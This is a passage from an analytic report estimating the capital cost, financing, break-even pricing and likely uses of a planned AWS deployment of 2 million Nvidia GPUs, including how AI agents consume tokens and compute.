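Bernstein assumes that a Vera Rubin rack draws 220 kW and that racks use 78 percent of a site's power, so 1 GW supports 3,557 racks. Those racks cost $32.3 billion, and the land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost another $15 billion. The same method gives $40.5 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell.

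The Portsmouth figure comes from a financial guarantee. According to 金融界's *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替* (2026), Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion in payments for the land, power and buildings of the campus's first 4.25 GW, which the source describes as IT power. That is $24.7 billion per gigawatt. The guarantee caps payments that may include years of rent or financing, so the construction cost is probably lower.

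In 2025, estimates were lower and further apart. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of $35 billion from Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein suggested that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive GPUs. Bernstein's own estimate has since risen by a third with Rubin, which supports that explanation.

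None of the 2025 figures should be used for this deployment. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the deployment would appear to cost $235 billion, which is less than the central estimate for the racks alone.

### Low, central and high totals

The equipment method needs two more inputs. The first is the cost of networks, storage and other servers outside the racks. Data Gravity found that getting a purchased GB300 rack into operation in an existing building adds about $0.7 million, or 14 percent, not counting the main network switches and storage. Some of that cost overlaps with the networking in Bernstein's rack price. The central estimate therefore adds 10 percent, with a range of 5 to 15 percent.

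The other input is the cost of buildings and power equipment. The central estimate uses Bernstein's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt. The low case uses $13 billion, which is the $14 billion of non-IT costs in Epoch's 2025 figure divided by the low case's PUE of 1.08. The high case uses $20 billion, which is the Portsmouth ceiling of $24.7 billion divided by the high case's PUE of 1.23.

| | Low | Central | High |
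|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of GPUs | Early delivery | Central | Late delivery |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | $4.5 million | $5.5 million | $6 million |
| Vera Rubin rack | $7.5 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| 72 Rubin Ultra packages | $9 million | $10.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Other IT equipment | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Facility power | 5.3 GW | 6.7 GW | 8.8 GW |
| Buildings and power equipment, per GW | $13 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
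| **Nvidia receives** | **$150 billion** | **$199 billion** | **$257 billion** |
| **Other equipment** | **$47 billion** | **$75 billion** | **$112 billion** |
| **Buildings and power** | **$69 billion** | **$100 billion** | **$176 billion** |
| **Total** | **$266 billion** | **$374 billion** | **$545 billion** |

The low-end prices allow for a discount to AWS and a fall in memory prices. As with power, the true capital cost is probably well inside the range.

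To estimate Nvidia's share, we assume it receives 80 percent of the price of each rack. Data Gravity found that Nvidia's share was more than 92 percent for GB300, but a Rubin rack contains a lot of flash storage from other companies. In Bernstein's breakdown, the processors, their memory and the networking make up about 80 percent. Nvidia could receive less from AWS because, according to Chu and colleagues, AWS has a version of the Vera Rubin rack that uses AWS's own network cards. Nvidia could receive more if it also sells network switches to AWS for use outside the racks.

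The $199 billion is a plausible amount of revenue for Nvidia. Spread over eight quarters, it is $25 billion a quarter, or 23 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for August to October 2026. That would be a very large share for one customer, but the share will shrink if Nvidia's revenue grows as the company expects.

The total leaves out the standalone Vera CPUs and any power plants that AWS pays for through its electricity contracts.

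### Reconciling the two methods

The central total of $374 billion is $57 billion more than Bernstein's cost per gigawatt implies. Most of the difference comes from the power setting. Bernstein's 220 kW per rack is close to MaxP, while the central power estimate assumes that AWS runs its Rubins at MaxQ, so 6.7 GW can power 27,800 racks instead of about 23,800. The extra racks cost about $36 billion at Bernstein's price. Equipment outside the racks adds another $25 billion, and the slightly cheaper mix of racks subtracts $4 billion.

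Running GPUs at lower power raises the cost per gigawatt but lowers the total cost because fewer buildings are needed. An analyst who multiplies a MaxQ power estimate by a MaxP cost per gigawatt will leave out the cost of thousands of racks.

Huang's figure of $60 billion gives a total of $353 billion or $402 billion, one below the central total and the other above it. This supports the central total only weakly, because Huang gave a round number and Nvidia's estimates include its own expected prices. Purchase orders, two analysts' estimates and the announced price rise are better evidence, because they all lead to a similar rack price.

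### When the money would leave Amazon

Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before the servers arrive, so it pays for the buildings well before the GPUs. If AWS spreads each building's cost evenly over those two years and installs GPUs at a steady pace through 2027 and 2028, it would spend an eighth of the total building cost in 2025, three eighths in each of 2026 and 2027, and the last eighth in 2028.

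Payments for equipment should fall between Nvidia's delivery dates and Amazon's installation dates. The table assumes 10 percent in 2026, 50 percent in 2027 and 40 percent in 2028.

| Year | Buildings and power | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12 billion | $0 | $12 billion |
| 2026 | $38 billion | $27 billion | $65 billion |
| 2027 | $38 billion | $137 billion | $175 billion |
| 2028 | $12 billion | $110 billion | $122 billion |

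Some of the spending falls in 2025, before the plan was announced in August 2026, because AWS was already building sites that will house some of the new GPUs. If AWS leases some of the buildings, part of the cost will appear as rent over many years instead of capital spending.

More of the equipment spending could fall in 2028. Nomura expects Nvidia to ship 75,000 NVL72 racks in 2027, up from 60,000 in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Yang adds that SpaceX and newer cloud companies may take 55 to 60 percent of Nvidia's racks, which would leave 30,000 to 34,000 for everyone else. Delivering half of both the August and March plans in 2027 would take about 20,800 of those, leaving little for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Either Nomura's forecast is too low or AWS will receive more than half of its GPUs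 in 2028. Delaying 10 percent of the equipment by a year would delay about $27 billion of spending.

### From capital to annual cost

The central estimate depreciates the equipment over five years, the short end of Amazon's five-to-six-year range. It assumes an average life of 20 years for the buildings and their cooling and electrical systems, because the buildings last for decades but the systems do not.

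Capital also has a cost, because lenders charge interest and shareholders expect a return. The estimate assumes 8 percent a year on half of the $374 billion, since on average about half of the investment has yet to be written off.

| Annual cost with all the GPUs running | Amount |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment over 5 years | $54.7 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings and power equipment over 20 years | $5.0 billion |
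| Cost of capital at 8% | $15.0 billion |
| Electricity, 44 TWh at 9.2 cents per kWh | $4.0 billion |
| Maintenance, staff and taxes (assumed) | $4.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$82.7 billion** |

The electricity price is the June 2026 average for US industrial customers, from Data Gravity. Electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the total, so power matters to AWS mainly because it limits how many GPUs can run.

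Epoch AI models the annual cost of a 1 GW data center by converting capital costs into equal yearly payments, which are 24 percent of the cost of servers and networks and 13 percent of the cost of the facility. Applied to AWS, those rates give $79 billion a year for depreciation and capital, compared with $75 billion in the table. Epoch's annual total for GB200 racks is $8.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The AWS estimate is about $14 billion per gigawatt, mostly because Rubin racks cost much more per watt.

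### The break-even price

If customers pay for 70 percent of the available hours, AWS sells about 12.3 billion GPU-hours a year from 2 million GPUs. To cover the full annual cost of $82.7 billion, it must charge about $6.74 per GPU-hour, or about $0.82 for each $10 billion of annual cost. With the low and high capital estimates, the required price is about $4.85 and $9.40 per GPU-hour, respectively.

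| Life of the equipment | 60% of hours sold | 70% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.34 | $9.72 | $8.00 |
| 4 years | $9.17 | $7.86 | $6.47 |
| 5 years | $7.87 | $6.74 | $5.55 |
| 6 years | $7.00 | $6.00 | $4.94 |

The share of hours sold can be well above the load factor used for electricity, because customers also pay for GPUs they reserve but leave idle.

In February, Chu and colleagues estimated the capital cost of Vera Rubin at $3.28 an hour, spread over every hour of a four-year life, whether or not that hour is sold. The equipment in the central estimate costs $3.90 an hour over the same period. Memory prices have risen since February, which probably explains much of the difference.

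Data Gravity cites a rental price of around $10.50 per GPU-hour for GB200 racks but adds that customers who commit to longer contracts pay well below that. AWS could discount that price by up to 36 percent and still cover the central cost estimate. It should also be able to charge more for Rubin, which does more work per hour. This suggests that AWS can make money at current prices, but the listed price of an older product is weak evidence of what AWS's largest customers have agreed to pay.

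### How long do GPUs keep their value?

Estimates of a GPU's useful life range from about three to seven years, and the choice has a large effect on the annual cost. In Epoch's model, a gigawatt of GB200 racks costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Microsoft, Google and Oracle use four to six years in their accounts, according to Data Gravity, while the AI cloud company CoreWeave uses six. Data Gravity puts Amazon nearer to four or five, a little below Amazon's own figure. SemiAnalysis uses four to be conservative.

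The dispute is about how much customers will pay for the chips once newer ones are available. Few people involved think the chips will stop working after three years. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin produces about 10 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per megawatt as Grace Blackwell, at about a tenth of GB200's cost per token. If that were true of all workloads, competition would soon push the rent on older racks below their running costs. AWS claims a much smaller gain, of around two and a half times the performance for inference.

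Even the modest figures are a problem for owners of older GPUs. On Data Gravity's assumptions, a GB300 bought in 2026 and depreciated over five years has a break-even price of about $3.30 per hour if 70 percent of its hours are sold, excluding any return on capital. On the same basis, the break-even price for the GPUs in the AWS deployment is about $5.50. A Rubin rack has 2.3 times the computing power of a GB300 rack, so once Rubin is plentiful, an hour on a GB300 should be worth only about $2.40. The owner would not recover the full cost at that price, but it would still make sense to keep the rack running, because operating it costs only about $0.55 to $0.95 per hour sold.

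Older GPUs keep more of their value while new ones are scarce, and the rise in memory prices also supports their value by making replacements more expensive. A power shortage has the opposite effect. If AWS has more demand than its electricity supply can serve, it will have a reason to replace working GB300s with Rubins, which do more computing per megawatt.

Rent can also fall gradually during a GPU's life. If it drops by 20 percent a year for five years, AWS would have to charge about $10 per hour in the first year to average $6.74, and would receive only about $4.10 in the fifth. The contracts of five years or more that Jassy described protect AWS from this decline as long as customers can keep paying, because a customer with a fixed price bears the loss if cheaper computing becomes available.

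Five years therefore seems reasonable for GPUs that customers have reserved for that long. Four would be safer for the rest, but AWS would then need about $7.90 per hour instead of $6.74. The GPUs that AWS installs at the end of 2028 carry the most risk, because it will have to recover their cost by 2033 while competing with several generations of hardware that Nvidia has not yet priced.

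## Comparing the deployment with Amazon's spending and other hyperscalers'

Amazon can probably afford the 2 million GPUs but will have to borrow part of the cost. If its capital spending grows by 40 percent a year after 2026, the GPUs would take up about 57 percent of the 2027 budget and 28 percent of the 2028 budget. The 2027 share looks too high given Amazon's other commitments, so Amazon will probably spend some of the money later than in the central estimate.

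### Amazon's spending and cash flow

Amazon's capital spending was $128.3 billion in 2025, after subtracting incentives and the proceeds of asset sales. Amazon first announced plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, on robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips. It raised the plan to $220 billion in July because of memory prices. Millward reported that Jassy kept that figure on the October earnings call and promised "meaningfully more in 2027".

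The table uses the cash flow statement that Amazon (2026) published with its second-quarter results, and the third-quarter results from Amazon (2026).

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
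| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

The business's cash from operations rose 29 percent in the year to September 2026, but its capital spending grew by more than 80 percent.

Amazon may spend more than the $220 billion it plans for 2026. It spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and $53.1 billion in the second. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports $75.9 billion for the third. That leaves about $48 billion of the plan for the fourth quarter, and another quarter like the third would bring the total to $248 billion. Spending could fall if Amazon paid early for scarce components, but a drop of more than a third in one quarter would be surprising when it is short of capacity.

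### What share of the budget would the GPUs take?

Amazon has not published a capital budget for 2027 or 2028, although Jassy said in October that it had planned its spending for the next eight to ten quarters. One reasonable guide is AWS's revenue, which he expects to grow by more than 40 percent in each year. The table assumes that capital spending grows at that rate or at half of it. It uses the central estimate of spending on the GPUs, with payments spread over the years as before.

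| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2 million GPUs | $65 billion | $175 billion | $122 billion |
| Amazon's budget with 20% growth | $220 billion | $264 billion | $317 billion |
| GPUs' share | 30% | 66% | 38% |
| Amazon's budget with 40% growth | $220 billion | $308 billion | $431 billion |
| GPUs' share | 30% | 57% | 28% |

Even with 40 percent growth, Amazon's 2027 budget would be tight. The company would have $133 billion left after paying for the August GPUs. If half of the March plan's 1 million GPUs also arrive that year, split evenly between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, their racks and related equipment would cost roughly $55 billion at the central prices. That would leave $78 billion for Trainium, ordinary servers, warehouses, satellites and the data centers AWS will need after 2028. Amazon's total capital spending in 2025 was $128 billion.

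Amazon could make room for the GPUs by spending more than $308 billion, getting a better price from Nvidia or leasing more of the buildings. Late deliveries, which already looked likely given Nomura's forecast of Nvidia's rack shipments, would also help. The estimate fits much better over 2027 and 2028 together. The GPUs would take about 40 percent of the two budgets with 40 percent growth, or 51 percent with 20 percent growth. Given Amazon's accounts, a total of about $375 billion is therefore possible, but $175 billion in 2027 seems too high.

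### Filling the gap

If Amazon's cash from operations grows by another 29 percent, it will reach about $217 billion in 2027. A capital budget of $308 billion would exceed that by about $90 billion, and Amazon would have to raise the difference or draw on its savings. It has already borrowed about that much in 2026.

| 2026 borrowing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Long-term debt raised from January to June | $67.0 billion |
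| Dollar bonds, July | At least $25 billion |
| Sterling bonds, September | $5.8 billion |
| Convertible bonds, December | $13 billion |
| **Total** | **At least $111 billion** |

The first row includes C$14 billion of bonds (about US$10 billion), the largest sale ever in that currency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). The July figure is the minimum Amazon was seeking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). In September it sold £4.25 billion of bonds, its first in sterling (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*). Amazon had $68.0 billion of senior notes outstanding at the end of 2025 (edgar.tools, *Debt*, reproducing details from Amazon's annual report), so its bond debt has probably more than doubled in a year.

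The December bonds are unusual because investors can exchange them for Amazon shares at about $341 each, 30 percent above the price on the day of the sale. In return, investors accepted interest of 0.75 percent a year until January 2030, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Amazon is spending about $1.4 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit how much a conversion would dilute existing shareholders. The rest can go to capital spending, acquisitions or repaying older debt (Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026)).

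Amazon used the borrowed money for acquisitions and stakes in private companies as well as data centers. In the first half of 2026, these deals took nearly $40 billion, while capital spending exceeded cash from operations by about $25 billion. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing to go public, which shows that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, one of AWS's largest customers, and committed up to $15 billion more.

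The debt is still a small burden for a company of Amazon's size. In the first half of 2026, Amazon paid $1.0 billion in interest on it, excluding interest added to the cost of construction projects, and generated $71.4 billion in cash from operations.

Leases are the other source of finance. At the end of 2025, Amazon had committed to pay $96.4 billion on leases that had not yet started, on top of $106.9 billion for operating leases already running, according to edgar.tools' copy of the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Amazon's annual report. The note doesn't separate data centers from warehouses and offices. About $62 billion of the $96.4 billion is due after 2030, by which time AWS will be replacing some of the GPUs.

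Jassy told analysts in October that AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods. He claimed that cloud providers that rent from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in AI computing, earn an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than they would with long leases. He was criticising competitors, so the exact figure deserves some doubt, but a lower margin is plausible because neoclouds need to make a profit too.

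According to the same note, no single vendor accounted for 10 percent or more of Amazon's purchases in 2025. If the August GPU plan goes ahead, Nvidia would receive about $100 billion from it in 2027 under the central estimate, probably enough to exceed 10 percent of Amazon's purchases that year.

### One accelerator every 14 seconds

In October, Jassy described AWS installing one accelerator every 14 seconds, which comes to 2.25 million a year. The August plan averages 1 million GPUs a year, 44 percent of that pace, or one every 32 seconds. If half the GPUs in each Nvidia plan arrive in 2027, AWS would have to install 1.5 million that year, or one every 21 seconds.

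By number of chips, then, the plan needs no increase in pace. But the comparison is loose, because the 14-second figure includes Trainium, and Jassy did not say what share of the accelerators were Nvidia's. The power and the cost both show that they cannot all resemble Rubin:

- At about 3.3 kW of facility power each, 2.25 million Rubins would need 7.4 GW of new capacity a year. AWS added 3.9 GW in 2025, and that also had to serve ordinary servers.
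- At about $137,000 each for the rack and related equipment, they would cost $309 billion a year, well above Amazon's capital budget for the whole company.

AWS must therefore be installing many chips that are cheaper and use less power than a Rubin. A million Rubins a year would take a disproportionate share of the money and power, possibly more than half of the capital budget for less than half of the chips. Jassy may also have been describing a particularly busy period, since he did not say how long AWS had kept up the pace.

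### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four big hyperscalers, but the others are not far behind. The 2026 figures in the table were reported by Fortune in October. They total about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. The central cost estimate for AWS's 2 million GPUs equals half of the 2026 total, although Amazon would spread the cost over about four years.

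| Company | 2026 capital spending | Example of an announced commitment | Size | Reliance on its own AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028 | About 6.7 GW (estimated) | High, with Trainium |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Up to 1 million of its own chips for Anthropic | More than 1 GW | Highest, with its tensor processing units (TPUs) |
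| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Nvidia systems for Anthropic | Up to 1 GW | Low, with Maia |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | AMD GPUs over several years | Up to 6 GW | Fairly low, with MTIA |

Each commitment is a single deal and does not represent the company's total expansion. Alphabet's dates from October 2025, Microsoft's from November 2025 and Meta's from February 2026, and all three have kept building since. The gigawatt figures for these deals could refer to either IT or facility power.

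Meta's plans are the most similar to Amazon's. In the same month as its AMD deal, Meta agreed to buy "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs from Nvidia, and even 2 million would match AWS's August plan. But Meta uses most of its computers for its own products, while AWS rents its computers to customers and can ask them to sign contracts before the servers arrive.

Alphabet, by contrast, trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, which it has developed for more than a decade, and buys Nvidia GPUs largely for cloud customers. It should therefore get more computing per dollar than a company that mainly pays Nvidia's prices. Microsoft, which depends heavily on Nvidia, probably gets the least computing per dollar. The capital spending in the table is thus an imperfect guide to which company will have the most computing power.

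The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta as well as at Amazon.

### Share of Nvidia's output and the world's computing power

In August 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July. Under the central estimate, AWS would pay Nvidia an average of $25 billion a quarter for the 2 million GPUs, equal to 26 percent of that revenue.

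AWS's share of Nvidia's revenue should fall as Nvidia grows. Four quarters like the one Nvidia reported in August would bring in $385 billion, and the 70 percent growth Nvidia expected at the time for fiscal 2028 would raise that to about $654 billion. AWS's $100 billion a year would be 15 percent of that. The share could be a little lower, because Nvidia has since raised its forecast.

Counting racks with Nomura's forecast gives a similar result. A million GPUs a year would fill about 13,900 NVL72 racks, or 19 percent of the 75,000 that Nomura expects Nvidia to ship in 2027. That makes AWS an important customer, but Nvidia cannot meet demand, so other buyers would probably take any GPUs freed by a delay at AWS.

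The deployment's share of the world's AI computing power is harder to estimate because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To apply that rate to the AWS deployment, we can convert all the chips to Blackwell Ultra equivalents, counting each Rubin as 2.3, in line with Nvidia's figure for the racks. We also count each Rubin Ultra as 2.3 because its specification isn't settled.

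| | Millions of Blackwell Ultra equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's NVL72 racks shipped in 2026 (60,000 racks) | 4.3 |
| The same racks in 2027, with 2.5-fold growth | 10.8 |
| The same racks in 2028, with 2.5-fold growth | 27.0 |
| AWS's 2 million GPUs, central mix | 4.3 |

AWS's order would provide about as much computing power as all the NVL72 racks that Nvidia ships in 2026, but 11 or 12 percent as much as the racks it ships in 2027 and 2028. The world total also includes TPUs, Trainium, AMD's chips and Nvidia's smaller servers. Assuming NVL72 racks provide between half and three quarters of all new AI computing power, AWS's GPUs would account for roughly 6 to 9 percent of the total for 2027 and 2028.

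The share depends heavily on growth continuing, and would be 8 to 13 percent if sales of computing power only doubled each year. Epoch's rate looks reasonable for 2027, at least. Nomura forecasts 25 percent more racks than in 2026, and if nearly all of them were Rubins, they would have 2.9 times the computing power of 2026's racks.

The deployment looked much larger next to all the AI chips sold as of 2025, needing power equal to about 30 percent of Epoch's estimate for those chips. The installed base is growing fast, so a share of computing power means little without a date. Counting all chips sold to date, Epoch estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, though it expects that growth to slow.

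### Why Amazon buys Nvidia's chips as well as its own

Amazon would make more money from a customer on Trainium than from the same customer on an Nvidia GPU, because it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin. Jassy has said that Trainium should eventually save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. Amazon's chip business, which also includes the Graviton CPU, passed a revenue run rate of $25 billion in July. Even so, Amazon would pay Nvidia about $200 billion for the additional GPUs.

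The simplest reason is that many customers want Nvidia's chips. On the July call, Jassy said that AWS has customers who will use them "for as long as we can foresee", according to StatementDog. These customers have often spent years writing and tuning software for Nvidia's GPUs, and moving it to another chip takes engineers and time. If AWS didn't offer Nvidia's GPUs, these customers could move to Microsoft or a neocloud and take their storage, databases and ordinary computing with them.

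Amazon is trying to lower that barrier. It recently open-sourced TorchNeuron, which it says lets existing code written with PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models, run on Trainium without being rewritten. Developers may still have to tune that code to make it run fast. If TorchNeuron works as well as Amazon says, it should weaken the case for Nvidia over time, but probably too late to affect most of this order.

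AWS also could not simply replace the 2 million GPUs with Trainiums, because it has already sold most of those. MarketBeat reported that by April, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium and reserved nearly all of the third generation. Jassy said in October that even short-term capacity on the previous generation was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. Using both Nvidia GPUs and Trainiums gives AWS more chips than relying on one of them, but both need high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage would affect both.

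Trainium also carries more risk for AWS, because Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the demand for it. If either cut back, AWS would have to find other customers able to use a chip that only AWS offers. An idle Nvidia GPU would be easier to rent out again because so much existing software runs on it, and that flexibility is part of what AWS gets for Nvidia's higher price.

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium chips outside AWS at the end of 2027. Those sales would bring in revenue and encourage more developers to support the chip. But while supplies are short, each chip sold to another company is one AWS cannot install, which could leave AWS more dependent on Nvidia during 2028.

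### Is the buildout overextended?

Investors have become nervous about the spending. Amazon's shares fell 5 percent in after-hours trading on 29 October, even though AWS had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years. According to Herrera, any sign of a slowdown scares those who worry about a bubble.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gave the best-known version of the sceptics' argument in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He doubled Nvidia's revenue because GPUs are about half the cost of a data center, then doubled it again because the companies that rent the computing power need a gross margin, which he put at 50 percent. The result is how much end users must eventually spend on AI products to justify the chips.

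Cahn's first step, doubling the $199 billion that Nvidia would receive, gives $398 billion, close to the central capital estimate of $374 billion. By his second step, people and businesses would have to spend about $800 billion on AI products running on these GPUs, or $160 billion a year over five years. About half of that would go to AWS. AWS's entire AI business had a revenue run rate of just over $25 billion in July. The GPUs' estimated cost of $82.7 billion a year is more than three times that run rate.

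The 2 million GPUs and their buildings would add about $60 billion a year to Amazon's depreciation. The whole company recorded $75.2 billion in the year to June 2026, including some video and lease costs. If revenue from the GPUs came in late or low, the added expense of about $15 billion a quarter would offset most of AWS's operating income, which was $17.8 billion in the third quarter.

Sceptics also point out that some of the demand depends on the investors' own money. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and Amazon is one of its largest backers. This circularity is limited, because Amazon's investments in Anthropic, including money it has only promised, come to at most $33 billion, or 30 percent of that commitment. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors, and it sold about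 $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press. However, Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers at least $390 billion in total, so a bad year for the company would hurt several of them at once.

Jassy has made the most detailed case that the spending follows demand. On the July call, he explained that Amazon has to start on its buildings early but buys servers and network equipment only a few months before using them, when it can see what customers want. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," he said. The equipment pays for itself in a little under three years on average and lasts at least five or six, while the building can hold five or six generations of servers over 30 years or more. Free cash flow is therefore lower while Amazon is putting up many buildings at once, and should recover when growth in spending slows.

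This is a good argument for the GPUs themselves. Equipment is $274 billion, or 73 percent, of the central estimate, so Amazon could in principle avoid most of the cost if demand weakened early enough, but a buyer in a shortage may have to commit well before delivery to keep its place in the queue. The three-year payback is also plausible for this deployment, though Jassy's average covers all kinds of servers. To recover $274 billion in three years after operating costs, with 70 percent of hours sold, AWS would have to charge about $8.10 per GPU-hour. That is more than the $6.74 it needs over five years but less than the listed price of around $10.50 for the older GB200.

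Demand is strong now. AWS's AI revenue run rate grew from over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Jassy's letter, to over $25 billion in the second. In July, Jassy called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). But much of this demand comes from AI companies that are betting on rapid growth, and the value of AWS's long contracts depends on whether those companies can pay.

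On balance, the evidence favours Jassy for the GPUs that arrive in 2027, most of which AWS should be able to rent out immediately. The GPUs due in late 2028 are riskier, and much depends on how fast AWS grows. At 40 percent a year, its revenue run rate would rise from $184 billion to about $361 billion in two years, and the GPUs would need to bring in a little under half of the increase to cover their annual cost. At 20 percent a year, the run rate would rise by only $81 billion, slightly less than the annual cost of the GPUs alone, before AWS pays for any new Trainiums.

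## Who will use the GPUs: agentic and physical AI

AI agents will probably use a third to a half of the computing time on the 2 million GPUs. Physical AI, the other use named in the title of the companies' announcement, will probably account for less than 5 percent. Most of the remaining time will go to training models and simpler uses such as chat. These shares are estimates because AWS and Nvidia have not published a split.

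### How an agent works through a task

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to a model, while an agent calls a model many times and acts on each reply. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice.

1. The agent's software sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of the tools available.
2. The model replies with a short command, such as a search of the shop's code for the word "payment". The GPU is then free to serve someone else.
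3. A CPU runs the command in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a mistake cannot damage the real shop.
4. The software adds the command and its result to the text so far, called the *context*, and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model asks for another tool, perhaps to edit a file or run a test, and the loop continues until the bug is fixed or the agent gives up.

A task can take 20 to 100 of these turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk.

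The context grows with every turn because the model retains nothing between calls. The GPU can keep its intermediate results for every earlier token in a *key-value cache* (KV cache), so that it only has to process the new text each time. But the GPU still reads the cache from memory for each token it writes, so a long context slows the agent down and fills memory that other users need.

### A worked token count

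The example below uses invented but realistic numbers. The agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and makes 50 calls. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 200 written by the model and 1,800 returned by a tool. Over the whole task, the model therefore reads

*50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.95 million tokens*

The chat reply has a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 500.

| | One chat reply | One agent task |
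|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 50 |
| New tokens read | 1,500 | 98,200 |
| Tokens read from the cache | 0 | 2,851,800 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 10,000 |
| **Total tokens** | **2,000** | **2,960,000** |
| **Price** | **$0.02** | **$2.17** |

The agent uses almost 1,500 times as many tokens as the chat reply, but most of them come from the cache, so the token count greatly overstates the difference in computing. Price is a better guide, though still a rough one. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) gives the rates used in the table for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which are $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, the agent task costs about 110 times as much as the chat reply.

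The example resembles real use. It has 295 input tokens for every output token, close to the ratio of about 300 that Nishball and colleagues report from their own work with the coding agent Claude Code, where more than 90 percent of input came from the cache. The task is fairly heavy, though. NVIDIA cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in which one agentic request uses 15 times the tokens of ordinary chat. At that rate, 50 calls would use 750 times as many.

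An agent also does more work than a single chat reply can. A programmer fixing the same bug with a chatbot might need dozens of replies and would have to run the tests by hand. Agents increase demand for computing partly because they take over that manual work.

### More memory, storage and CPUs

While an agent's tools run, keeping its cache in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory takes up expensive space, but deleting it means the GPU has to process the whole context again on the next call. In the example, the GPU would process 30 times as many input tokens without a cache. SemiAnalysis describes a compromise in which the system moves caches to ordinary memory or flash storage and brings them back when needed. This helps explain why Vera Rubin racks contain so much more of both than the first Blackwell racks.

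Software can also reduce the strain. In November, AWS added Nvidia's Dynamo to one of its services for running models. Buck says Dynamo lets customers scale prompt-reading and answer-writing separately and sends requests to machines that can reuse earlier work. The savings could be large for agents, which mostly reread old text.

The tools run on CPUs. A Vera Rubin rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, the same ratio as a Blackwell rack, so the extra CPUs for agents have to come from outside the rack. The August agreement includes standalone Vera CPUs for this purpose, which AWS and Nvidia were still working to bring to AWS in December. AWS may not need many, because its own Graviton CPUs can do the same job. In 鲍's account of the October earnings call, Jassy claimed that Graviton offers 30 to 40 percent better performance for its price than the alternatives.

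OpenAI's first deal with AWS gives a rough idea of how many CPUs agents might need. It gave OpenAI access to "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs and the option to expand to "tens of millions of CPUs" for agentic work. These CPUs are almost certainly individual cores, since tens of millions of whole server chips would need several gigawatts. If OpenAI took 30 million cores for 300,000 GPUs, it would have 100 per GPU. At that ratio, 2 million GPUs would need 200 million cores. At the 5 watts per core assumed earlier for Graviton, they would add 1 GW to the central power estimate of 6.7 GW. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI may not use its full option and not every GPU will run agents. AWS could also supply some of the cores from the growth in ordinary servers it already has to plan for.

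Agents could also make a data center's load steadier, because they can work through the night and companies can schedule long jobs for hours when computing is cheap. This would push the load factor above the 0.75 in the central estimate. The time agents spend waiting for tools would not necessarily lower it, because a GPU can serve other agents in the meantime.

### How many agents is 2 million GPUs?

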